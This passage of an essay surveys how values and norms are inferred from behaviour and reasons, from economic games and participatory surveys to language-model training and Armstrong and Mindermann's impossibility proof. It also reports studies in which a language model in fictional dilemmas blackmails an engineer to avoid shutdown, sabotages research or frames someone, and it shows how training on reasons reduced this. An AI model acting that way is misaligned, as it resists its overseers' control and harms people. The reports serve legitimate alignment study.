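| Playing the responder | 86.7% | 8.2 |
| Asking "what if" questions | 83.5% | 1.8 |

The questions did nearly as well with less than a quarter of the interactions. The program found a single answer in 97 per cent of cases when it could set the norm to anything between 0 and 1,000, but it lost most of this advantage when it was limited to realistic norms.

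Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that ignoring the remaining ambiguity could lead to unethical actions. The danger was probably small in this game, because many of the answers that fitted after ten rounds were close together. Their standard deviation was only 0.021 on a wealth-versus-fairness scale almost two units long. The simulated players may not be a reliable guide to how people behave, since by the tenth round they demanded 647 on average, while the human players demanded 584.

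### How people read one another's motives

The way someone splits a fixed sum cannot show whether they are generous or dislike inequality, because every coin they give to a poorer player also narrows the gap. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis therefore used games in which the total varies. A chooser picks one of two fixed allocations, and the other player has no say, which also rules out fear of rejection as a motive. If the options are 3 points each, or 3 for the chooser and 5 for the other player, a generous chooser gives the other player 5, while one who dislikes inequality picks 3 each.

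In the first experiment, 83 students watched four programmed choosers and predicted their later choices. A selfish chooser counted only its own points, a utilitarian one counted both players' points equally, and a competitive one subtracted the other player's points from its own. The fourth tried to lose points. The first three often made the same choice:

| Option, compared with the alternative | Selfish | Utilitarian | Competitive |
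|---|---|---|---|
| 4 more for itself, 2 more for the other | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |
| 2 more for itself, 4 more for the other | Takes it | Takes it | Refuses |
| 2 less for itself, 4 more for the other | Refuses | Takes it | Refuses |

The first option does not distinguish between these three at all, but the second and third together identify each of them.

Stanley and colleagues model the students as observers who assign a probability to every combination of two weights, one for the chooser's own points and one for the other player's. After each choice, the observer raises the probability of the combinations that made that choice likely. The researchers used a loss score, where lower is better, to measure how well the model matched the students' predictions, not how often those predictions were right. The model scored 5,811, which is equivalent to giving each of the 13,280 predictions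 a probability of about 65 per cent. The paper reports a loss of 13,272 for chance, but this is too high, since giving both options a probability of one half would produce a loss of about 9,200. The model still clearly beats this lower figure, and it beats more than 15,000 models in which observers sort choosers into a few types, the best of which scored about 8,470. The students apparently thought of selfishness and generosity as matters of degree.

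In the second experiment, 73 students took turns making choices and predicting one another's choices. As choosers, they disliked being ahead of the other player more than being behind. As predictors, they initially expected others to dislike being behind more. So people also start with mistaken assumptions about motives, at least those of strangers in such a game. The students knew they might meet again, so some apparent kindness may have been strategic.

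The choices also fit more than one explanation. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 formulas and found that the best one achieved 95.4 per cent of the improvement over chance that came from fitting a separate formula to each student. But a second formula described 37 of the 73 students better. In the first formula, people compare the two options with each other, while in the second they judge each payoff as a gain or loss from a middle value of 3. A learner could therefore predict a group well with the first formula and still be wrong about how half its members decide.

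### Choosing against one's own preference

These models all assume that people choose what they prefer, apart from occasional mistakes. The economist Amartya Sen rejected this assumption in *Rational Fools* (1977). In one of his examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy gets annoyed, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got.

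The first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, even though he wanted the large one. Sen calls this commitment, which means choosing something a person expects to be worse for them than an available alternative. He contrasts it with sympathy, where another person's welfare affects one's own. A person who feels ill because others are being tortured has a selfish reason to oppose torture, while someone who feels no worse but thinks it wrong, and is ready to act against it, opposes it out of commitment.

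A robot that watched the first boy always take the small apple would conclude that he liked small apples, and might keep serving them to him. The objection is less damaging for a robot that only has to learn which norms he follows, because his choice shows that he puts politeness before a bigger apple. The mistake is to treat the same weights as a measure of what is good for him. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' model captures part of this distinction by separating an agent's own values from the norms it copies from others. They mention a person who works overtime because colleagues do, against their own values. In Sen's story, however, the boy's complaint reveals the difference, which suggests asking people for their reasons.

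### When choices and reasons disagree

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) compares people's choices with their reasons, using a survey about energy policy. In 2020, 1,376 people divided 100 points among six policies for the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Of these, 876 explained at least one of their choices in writing, and annotators marked the values mentioned in the explanations. The paper focuses on five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

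Their method for estimating a citizen's values from choices alone counts a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 explanations, across all participants, connect the two. The value's score is the total number of points the citizen gives to the policies it is relevant to. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six policies, so it scores 100 for every citizen, however they divide their points. The method can therefore never rank another value above cost-effectiveness.

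Explanations can correct this. Suppose a citizen gives 60 points to "inhabitants do it themselves" and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places. She explains only the first choice and mentions only self-determination. The program infers that the values it had ranked above self-determination were not her reasons for that choice, and takes away the points they received from it:

| Value | Score from choices | Score after her explanation |
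|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

It then breaks the three-way tie in favour of self-determination, the only value she mentioned. But the correction also arbitrarily ranks leadership and cooperation above nature, although she mentioned none of them.

Liscio and colleagues found that resolving such conflicts brought the estimates closer to those of human evaluators. This is a useful check, though the evaluators were judging other people's values. They also proposed that the program first question the citizens whose choices and explanations differ most, to check whether it has interpreted them correctly. In a simulation where the annotators' labels stood in for the citizens' answers, this worked about as well as standard ways of selecting whom to ask. *Decentralized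 Value Systems Agreements* (2026) uses the estimates to group citizens with similar values, which could help the municipality propose different policies for different areas.

The method gives explanations priority over choices because of the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate, so it should appear in the reasons they give. This holds only if they did deliberate. Liscio and colleagues explicitly set aside the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that moral choices come from intuition rather than reasoning. If Haidt is right, people may work out their reasons after choosing.

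In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), participants filled in a paper survey of moral opinions that secretly reversed some of the statements they had just rated. Most of the reversals went unnoticed, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of their original position. A program that gave such arguments priority would record values that the participants had rejected minutes earlier. A person's explanations are therefore better evidence when they agree with that person's choices in several situations than when they contradict those choices.

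### Asking only when values conflict

A household agent that asked about every decision would interrupt people too often to be useful. Chaput's thesis chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* describes agents that ask only when they detect a dilemma and then reuse the answer. The agents manage electricity in a simulated neighbourhood and consider four values: affordability, comfort, inclusiveness and environmental sustainability.

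The agents keep a separate score for each value, because a combined score can hide a conflict. An action that scores 0.5 on two values has the same average as one that scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The procedure has four steps:

1. In a training phase, the agent tries out actions and learns how well each serves each value.
2. In use, it discards every action that another action matches or beats on all values and beats on at least one.
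3. It compares the remaining actions with minimum levels set by the user, such as 80 per cent of the best possible score for comfort and 75 per cent for affordability. If none of them reaches every minimum, the situation is a dilemma.
4. The user picks an action and marks the range of situations where the agent should repeat it, for example certain hours of the day.

The agent needed far fewer questions when the user marked the range. An earlier version grouped situations automatically and produced 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps, each of which would have needed a question. With user-marked ranges, the agent asked 42 questions in 10,000 steps, most of them in the first 50 steps. The agent also removed near-duplicate actions, so the user compared two to six options instead of up to 25.

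The only human user was Chaput, who had set the minimum levels so high that every step counted as a dilemma. The low number of questions is also weak evidence that the agent learned the right preferences. A user who marked every possible situation as one range would be asked only one question, and the agent would then repeat that answer in both summer and winter. To test the method, researchers would have to ask users about some of the situations the agent had settled on its own.

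Even so, the questions have an advantage over a survey because they concern a situation the user is actually in, and the user has to live with the result. But such situations arise at inconvenient times, and users won't want to get up at night to resolve a dilemma about heating.

### Dilemmas invented for the purpose

A learner can make up dilemmas instead of waiting for them to occur. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested that their program could pose new dilemmas to people to narrow its weights. For instance, the housekeeper's behaviour showed only that noise was between two and four times as important as dirt, so the program could ask her what she would do during a phone call lasting three steps. If each question tests the middle of the remaining range, each answer halves it, so ten consistent answers would narrow it about a thousandfold.

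Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, propose doing this with the general public. Researchers write short scenarios that vary the conflicting values systematically, and a program derives a general rule from the answers. In their illustration, a patient refuses medicine, and a care robot must either accept the refusal or notify the doctor. For each option, whole numbers record how far it satisfies or violates the duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. A rule derived from such cases could be to notify the doctor in either of two situations:

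- Notifying does better than accepting by at least 1 on preventing harm.
- Notifying does better by at least 2 on doing good, and worse by no more than 1 on autonomy.

The robot would then let someone refuse a pill that brought slight relief (a benefit of 1), but not one that prevented harm. People can read and dispute such a rule more easily than a set of weights. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the public may be biased or poorly informed, and that a majority may impose its interests on a minority. Somebody also has to score the harm or benefit in each scenario before anyone answers.

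Some evidence suggests that knowing people's values helps to predict how they want conflicts settled. Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, studied conflicts about location sharing, such as when an app has committed to show one person where the user is and to hide it from another. Among 396 people, knowing the users' values significantly improved predictions of which commitment they wanted the app to keep. Knowing which commitment was more recent also significantly improved predictions. This gives some empirical support to the calculus in which a later statement overrides an earlier one, although recency was only one factor among several.

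What people want in a described conflict may still differ from what they do in a real one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). Participants chose whether to give one mouse an electric shock or let five other mice receive it. The shock was fake, but they did not know that. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did, and people were twice as likely to spare the single mouse in a hypothetical version as in the real one. A learner that relied on the hypothetical answers would overestimate how much people's reluctance to cause harm themselves affects what they do.

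People may decide badly under pressure and afterwards endorse the answer they gave when calm, so their real choices are not necessarily a better guide to how a robot should act. But a program that combines real choices with people's answers without distinguishing them will wrongly treat the difference as noise or a change of mind.

The ultimatum game study could not detect this problem, because its simulated proposers answered "what if" questions with the same formula that governed their play. With human players, eight more rounds of the actual game might reveal more than two hypothetical questions would. A learner cannot stage real conflicts involving norms against injury, so it has to rely on hypothetical ones. It could first find out how far to trust a person's answers by testing them where mistakes are harmless. If the housekeeper says she would wait for a three-step phone call to end,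 the robot can watch what she does during the next such call.

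## Language models: learning from examples, learning from reasons, and being observed

The learners in the grid worlds learned only from a demonstrator's actions. A language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, can also learn from the reasons people give, because it receives both actions and reasons as text. Language models now run the most capable artificial agents, which write software, browse the web and send messages. These models acquire norms in three main ways, none of which relies mostly on watching people act.

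The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The demonstrators are all the people who wrote the text, together with the characters they invented. Their writing includes rules, excuses and complaints about people who broke the rules, so it is richer evidence of norms than a recording of movements. It also includes threats and lies, and a model that predicts text well has to predict those too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's models behave in fictional dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that the model fell back on expectations about AI learned from science fiction.

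The second way is training on human ratings. People compare or rate a model's answers, and a separate program called a preference model learns to predict their judgements. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the preference model scores highly. The language model produces the behaviour and people only judge it, so there is no demonstrator in the usual sense. Of the three ways, this is the closest to IRL, because the preference model is a reward function inferred from people's choices. The preference model can fail in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they used a preference model to select good responses to their dilemmas than when they used a language model. They think the preference model was bad at evaluating such cases. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas in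 the dilemmas the model acts on its own.

In the third way, a company writes principles for how its model should behave, and a language model writes, judges or corrects answers according to them. The company then trains its model on the results. The demonstrator is therefore a language model applying the principles, and the people who wrote them are more like legislators than demonstrators.

### Examples with and without reasons

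In one of the dilemmas, an AI with the goal of serving American interests learns from a company's emails that the company is about to shut it down and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the shutdown, is having an affair. The AI can pursue its goal by blackmailing him. The other dilemmas offer chances to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time on average.

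Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on cases like the test. Claude generated similar scenarios, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. Training on these transcripts only reduced misbehaviour to 15 per cent.

They then produced new transcripts with extra instructions. The most effective version told the AI to think carefully about its role and, if it found a rule unjust, to object openly but leave the final decision to humans. The researchers then removed these instructions and trained the model only on the responses, which now discussed the ethics of the situation more often. This reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent.

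A third set of transcripts was much less like the test. In these, a user has a dilemma, such as whether to break a norm to reach a reasonable goal, and Claude gives advice. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it using the relevant section of its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

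| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar cases | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| Good conduct with reasons, more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as 28 times as much data on cases like the test. The quality of the answers, rather than their subject, made most of the difference, since the advice reduced misbehaviour only to 19 per cent without the final rewriting.

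Training on cases similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of a broader range of situations. The model trained on advice did best overall in these audits. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on cases like the test. The model almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on similar cases had therefore made the test less useful as a warning of misbehaviour elsewhere.

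Reasons are probably only part of the explanation. The 85-million-token set also contained reasons, but the model trained on it did worse in the audits than the one trained on advice. Learning from situations unlike the test seems to have helped too. The extra instructions may also have improved the responses in other ways, such as by making the AI more willing to defer to people.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated what the AI was thinking as it decided what to do. In related tests, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues are not certain which features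 of the stories matter. They believe the characters' good psychological health is important, for instance staying calm in difficult conversations, but accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

These results suggest that examples of good conduct are a weak way to teach a language model norms. An AI that declines to blackmail Kyle might be following a rule against blackmail, respecting the company's right to shut it down, or avoiding anything that looks like a test. These motives lead to different behaviour in other situations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They found that models given documents about different sets of principles, then trained on identical examples, could end up with different values. For example, a model trained to recommend repairing old phones might learn to value either thrift or the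 environment, depending on the documents.

These experiments did not test IRL, so they don't show that it would fail. The training made the example responses more probable, but no program inferred a reward that would explain them. An IRL program could try to infer what an agent values from its refusal to take an easy way to avoid being shut down. It might generalise better than a model that learned to reproduce such refusals, or it might attribute the wrong value to the agent.

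They also don't show that a model's stated reasons cause its behaviour. The transcripts contained the explanations a user would see, and the researchers had turned off the model's separate private reasoning. The survey with the secretly reversed answers showed that people can argue sincerely for positions they did not hold, and a model could likewise learn to give good reasons without acting on them. The low rates of misbehaviour are therefore better evidence than the explanations.

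### When written principles conflict

OpenAI publishes its principles in a document called the Model Spec. In October 2026, it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that these values often conflict. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he writes that the way the document settles conflicts is fundamentally unchanged.

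That way is a "chain of command", which ranks instructions mainly by where they come from. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published that March, explains the main levels:

| Kind of principle | What can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Nothing a user or developer says | Do not help anyone make a bomb |
| User-level default | An explicit instruction | Approach questions objectively |
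| Guideline | An explicit or implied preference | Use a suitable tone |

This is a strict order of priority, like the one the shopping robot used for stealing. A request for a bomb cannot outweigh the hard rule, however much the user wants one, but a request to be roasted overrides the default against abusive language.

A ranking by source does not help when two conflicting principles have the same rank. For such cases, OpenAI gives the model a list of considerations and some worked examples. An agent about to delete files, for instance, should favour reversible actions and avoid unpleasant surprises, but it also has to finish the task efficiently. The document gives no weights for these considerations, so the model has to judge how much each one counts.

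*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes one of the new examples, which concerns privacy. A user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. She has mentioned in another conversation that she is pregnant, and the model should keep this out of the message. The example is easy because the model can ask for a different restaurant without giving the reason, which both helps the user and protects her privacy. It would be harder if she had asked the model to answer her colleagues' questions and one colleague asked why the restaurant had to change. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples for having answers so clear that they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

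The revised document also limits what a model may do with its guesses about people's values. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection as a decision they have made. The same limit would make sense for a robot that has learned someone's priorities by watching them. Even if the robot has correctly inferred that a housekeeper usually puts quiet before cleanliness, it should not refuse to vacuum when she asks.

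Anthropic's constitution relies less on rules of this kind. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision has, if anything, widened the difference. In one response after the advice training, Kutasov and colleagues' model had to apply more general principles, because the constitution does not mention the test directly. It considered five options, including blackmailing Kyle and telling his superiors about the affair. It rejected both as misuses of private information and accepted the shutdown because the company's leaders had properly approved it.

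Judgement of this kind can deal with cases that nobody foresaw, but it is harder to predict and dispute than rules. OpenAI argues that making a model more intelligent does not settle how it should trade one value against another, and that people can object to a company's chosen trade-offs if its rules are published. Published rules only serve this purpose if models follow them. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A model may therefore act on different priorities from the written ones, and researchers have to observe its behaviour to find out whether it does.

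### Inferring a model's priorities from its answers

Conflicts between values can reveal a model's priorities, just as they can reveal a person's. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. They had language models write a request that set the two values in each pair against each other. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one request, a user who has to present to the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph saying that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve the company's computing costs, with no caveats. A model can do exactly what the user asks or give advice that is good for the business.

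Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (the answer strongly opposes the value) to 6 (it strongly favours it) and placed the answers on it. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. If six models scored 5 and six scored 2, the disagreement would be 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. Among more than 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

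Zhang and colleagues then used disagreement to look for faults in OpenAI's Model Spec as it stood in 2025. OpenAI had trained five of the models to follow the spec, so if their answers differed widely and all broke it, there might be no answer that complied. Three language models, judging by majority vote, found that all five answers broke the spec in 0.7 per cent of the scenarios with the least disagreement and 9.7 per cent of those with the most.

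Some of these cases revealed real contradictions. When a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has a legitimate use in research, refusing violates the principle "assume best intentions", and answering violates the principles on safety. But even where the models disagreed most, at least one of the five answers passed in about 90 per cent of scenarios, so contradictions were uncommon. The judges also flagged answers when they were unsure, so some of the 9.7 per cent may be unclear cases rather than contradictions. Any two judges agreed on only 68 to 77 per cent of answers. For example, one judge saw no false statements in a science curriculum that left out evolution at a parent's request, while another considered the omission itself a failure of accuracy.

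The models also differed by company, with Claude models giving more emphasis to ethical responsibility, Gemini models to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to efficiency. Zhang and colleagues call these value priorities, but their method compares models with one another, using Claude 4 Opus to name the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others did. Grok could emphasise efficiency more than Claude does and still put ethics first whenever the two conflict. To find out how a single model ranks these values, researchers would have to vary the stakes, as the phone calls of different lengths did for the housekeeper. They could keep the gain in efficiency the same, increase the harm step by step, and note where the model changes its answer.

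Random pairs of values may also have little to do with each other. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) therefore takes its conflicts from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic human values in a circle so that neighbouring values serve compatible goals and opposite values conflict. This gives 12 pairs, such as power and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). These conflicts are easier to interpret than random ones, though values that are opposed in people need not be opposed in a language model.

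### Thirty-six characters in a dungeon

It is easier to tell what a model's answers favour than why it gives them. *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, by Starace and Soule, measured how much of an agent's character a program can recover from the agent's actions. They instructed a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to play 36 characters in a text-based dungeon game, each combining one of four motivations with one of nine "belief systems".

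The possible motivations were to collect wealth, stay safe, explore or finish the game quickly. The belief systems were moral outlooks borrowed from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Each combines an attitude to rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic) with an attitude to others (good, neutral or evil). A lawful good character, for example, respects rules and wants to help people.

The characters walked through a grid of 100 rooms and decided what to do about the objects and people they met. For instance, a heavy golden idol would attract a character who wanted wealth but slow down one in a hurry. An officer could offer power in return for help with a corrupt scheme. The games produced over 1.5 million behavioural sequences, of which the researchers used about 1.2 million. They trained programs on games with known characters and tested them on other games. The programs received descriptions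 of the situations, the actions and the questions the characters asked, but not the characters' reasons for acting.

| | Possible answers | Accuracy by guessing | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | 25% | 98–100% |
| Belief system | 9 | 11% | 34% |

Starace and Soule attribute the gap to the number of motives that can lead to the same act. Picking up every valuable object is a clear sign of wanting wealth, but a character may help a stranger out of kindness, because a rule requires it or in the hope of a favour. Exploiting people has fewer innocent explanations, and the program did best on chaotic evil characters, identifying 59 per cent of them but only 23 per cent of lawful neutral ones. More evidence of the same kind helped little. The accuracy of an earlier type of program rose from 19 to 23 per cent when the researchers increased the share of rooms that tested the characters'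 values from 30 to 81 per cent and added the characters' questions.

Part of the gap may come from the design of the game. Each encounter tested one outlook, and the scoring could treat closely related outlooks as identical. If lawful good and neutral good characters should both free a prisoner, an observer can't tell them apart by whether they do. The two outlooks call for different actions when a rule forbids freeing the prisoner, so observers might learn much more from a game built around such conflicts.

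The labels may also be unreliable. In one of the paper's examples, a warden offers a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners, and the character reports him to the authorities. The action still scored 0.9 out of 1 for fitting the character. Starace and Soule attribute such behaviour to Llama's safety training. If a model told to be evil protects prisoners, its instructions don't accurately describe the values behind its actions, and a program that fails to infer the label from those actions is not necessarily wrong.

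The results did not carry over well even to other language models. When the researchers applied the same programs to games played by three other models, accuracy fell to about 60 per cent for motivations and to between 11 and 22 per cent for belief systems. They did not retrain the programs on these models' games, so the figures measure how well the programs transfer, not how much could be learned from the models' behaviour.

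People differ from all these players in ways that could change either result. Each character in the game is told to stick to one goal, while a person in a supermarket may want to save money, get home quickly and avoid a neighbour on the same trip, so human motivations are probably harder to recover than the 98 per cent suggests. Human moral outlooks could be harder to recover too, since they do not fall into nine types and nobody can supply the correct labels for training. But they could be easier, because people's convictions affect what they do for years and in many settings, whereas the characters' outlooks came from a prompt and lasted for one game.

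## A proof that behaviour alone does not reveal values

People's values are not labelled, unlike those of the characters in the dungeon game. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without labels or some other assumption, any amount of a person's behaviour is compatible with every possible set of values.

Behaviour depends on what a person values and on how the person turns those values into actions, including any mistakes and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part a planner, and it corresponds to the behavioural model. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. The example of the woman on her way to the café was a simpler case of this problem. The observer could learn from her choices only the product of her reliability β and the difference in value between helping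 and walking on. That observer knew the form of the behavioural model, but the observer in the proof does not.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Suppose Nora crosses a park from the gate to a bench. The direct route takes two steps and crosses a flower bed, which a sign forbids visitors to enter. She takes the path around it, which takes four steps. Most people would infer that she wants to reach the bench, respects the sign and acts sensibly. The proof that any other values would fit as well has four steps:

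1. Write down Nora's behaviour as a policy π, a complete list of what she does in every situation. Assume that the observer knows all of it.
2. Choose any reward function R, for example one point for every flower trampled.
3. A behavioural model is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Define a model p that returns π whatever reward function it receives.
4. Then p(R) = π, so an agent with the values R and the behavioural model p would do exactly what Nora does.

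The proof does not depend on the choice of R, so it holds for every reward function. It also holds for norms, since a list of norm weights can replace R in each step.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it implies that watching Nora for longer wouldn't reveal her values, because the observer already knows everything she would do. Watching her in other parks wouldn't help either, because her policy can include what she does there, and p can return a different route for each park. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further assumption.

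### Absurd explanations that fit perfectly

The paper describes three "degenerate" explanations that fit any behaviour. Applied to Nora, they are:

| Explanation | What Nora values | How she acts |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Nothing | She follows a fixed routine, whatever her values are |
| A reward for each act | She gains a point for each step she actually takes and nothing for any other | She always takes the step with the highest immediate reward |
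| Perversity | She loses a point for each step she actually takes and nothing for any other | She always takes the step with the lowest immediate reward |

Each of these predicts her route perfectly, and she has no interest in the bench or the flowers under any of them. The differences matter to a robot meant to help her. If she acts from habit, nothing the robot does can make her better or worse off, but if she is perverse, the robot should stop her from walking.

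A separate result is that reversing both Nora's values and her way of acting in the sensible explanation leaves her predicted behaviour unchanged. In the reversed version, she longs to trample the flowers and hates the bench, but always does the opposite of what would satisfy her. The mathematics alone cannot exclude this. For example, Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner minimises a number that they call a cost, but the same calculation also describes an agent that minimises its own reward.

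Opposite values can explain the same act even when people are trying to get what they want. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting so confidently that he might have the one hand that beats it. Alice stays in the game. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Someone who could see how she reached her decision could tell which was true, but only if they already knew which processes in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's confidence.

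### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often use Occam's razor to reject absurd explanations in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Suppose the shortest program for Nora's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. Any explanation that consists of values and a behavioural model becomes a program for her behaviour when we add an instruction to apply the model to the values. If that instruction takes 20 bits, every explanation must be at least 980 bits long, since a shorter one would give a program of under 1,000 bits. The habit explanation needs only the 1,000-bit program and an instruction to ignore her values, which might take 30 bits, so it is at most 50 bits longer than the shortest possible explanation.

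A habit need not take longer to describe than a purpose, even though its description has to cover what Nora does everywhere. The shortest program for the habit could be "act like a sensible person who wants to reach the bench and respects the sign". Someone who explains Nora's behaviour as habit can use this program and still deny that she values anything.

A difference of 50 bits matters, because in the usual version of Occam's razor every extra bit halves an explanation's probability. A sensible explanation that was 50 bits shorter than the degenerate ones would be far more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need sensible explanations to be considerably longer than degenerate ones, which they argue for but state only as a conjecture. Their argument is that a sensible explanation has to specify how far each of a person's choices falls short of their values, and human biases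 are intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible for a whole human life but less so for someone as easy to describe as Nora.

The reversed explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture. It differs from the sensible one only by two minus signs, so the two explanations are about equally long.

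All these lengths depend on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the sensible explanation is the single symbol "0" and all the others are enormously long. The results therefore apply only to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward function, have short programs. What makes a language reasonable is an open problem. But choosing a language because it makes the sensible explanation short requires already knowing which explanation is sensible.

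Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the habit explanation, because ignoring values takes no time. Limiting the complexity of only the values or only the behavioural model does not help either, because each degenerate explanation keeps one of them trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which Nora acts from habit in the park and collects a reward for each act at home.

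### How badly a robot could do

A robot that acts on the wrong values can do great harm, as judged by the person's true values. Its regret is the difference, measured by those true values, between the best result it could have achieved and the result it did achieve.

Suppose a robot must either lock the park gate or leave it open, and can't tell whether Nora values these options at 1 and −1 or at −1 and 1. Whichever it chooses, its regret could be 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, whatever a robot does, some reward function that behaviour alone cannot rule out gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

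This describes the worst case. A robot that thought Nora was unlikely to hate benches could expect to do much better, but only because it had assumed something her behaviour does not show.

### When the observer knows how people choose

A milder ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the behavioural model, because different rewards can still explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change what is best. More varied evidence can reduce the rest, as it did for the housekeeper when the phone calls varied in length. If Nora always does what is best for her, and goes around the bed when the detour takes six extra steps but crosses it when the detour takes seven, then entering the bed must be at least as bad for her as six extra steps and at most as bad as seven.

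This calculation is unreliable if we doubt that she is rational. She may dread long walks and imagine each extra step to be twice as tiring as it really is. In that case, the bed is as bad for her as 12 to 14 real steps. Watching her choose between the bed and longer or shorter detours can't show whether she exaggerates the effort, because each choice depends on how tiring she imagines the steps to be.

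*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. It gives a formula for a reward that fits any noisily rational person perfectly. The reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If Nora takes the path nine times in ten, the path gets a reward of −0.11 and the bed gets −2.30. With β = 1, these numbers reproduce her behaviour exactly. Under these rewards, as under the reward for each act, she takes every step for its own sake.

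Here a second environment does help. If gardeners swapped the flower bed and the path, this reward would still predict that Nora walks in the same direction nine times in ten, which would now take her into the flowers. Nora would actually go the other way, so the observer could rule this reward out. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its rewards up to a constant.

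### When the observer is slightly wrong

In practice, an observer has some model of how the demonstrator behaves, but the model isn't exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong the standard models can be before a learner draws false conclusions. They assume unlimited data and distinguish a learner that only has to find the best behaviour in the environment where it watched the demonstrator from one that has to rank all possible policies there correctly.

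| The learner assumes that the demonstrator | It still finds the best behaviour if | It still ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | The assumption is exactly right | Never, apart from trivial cases |
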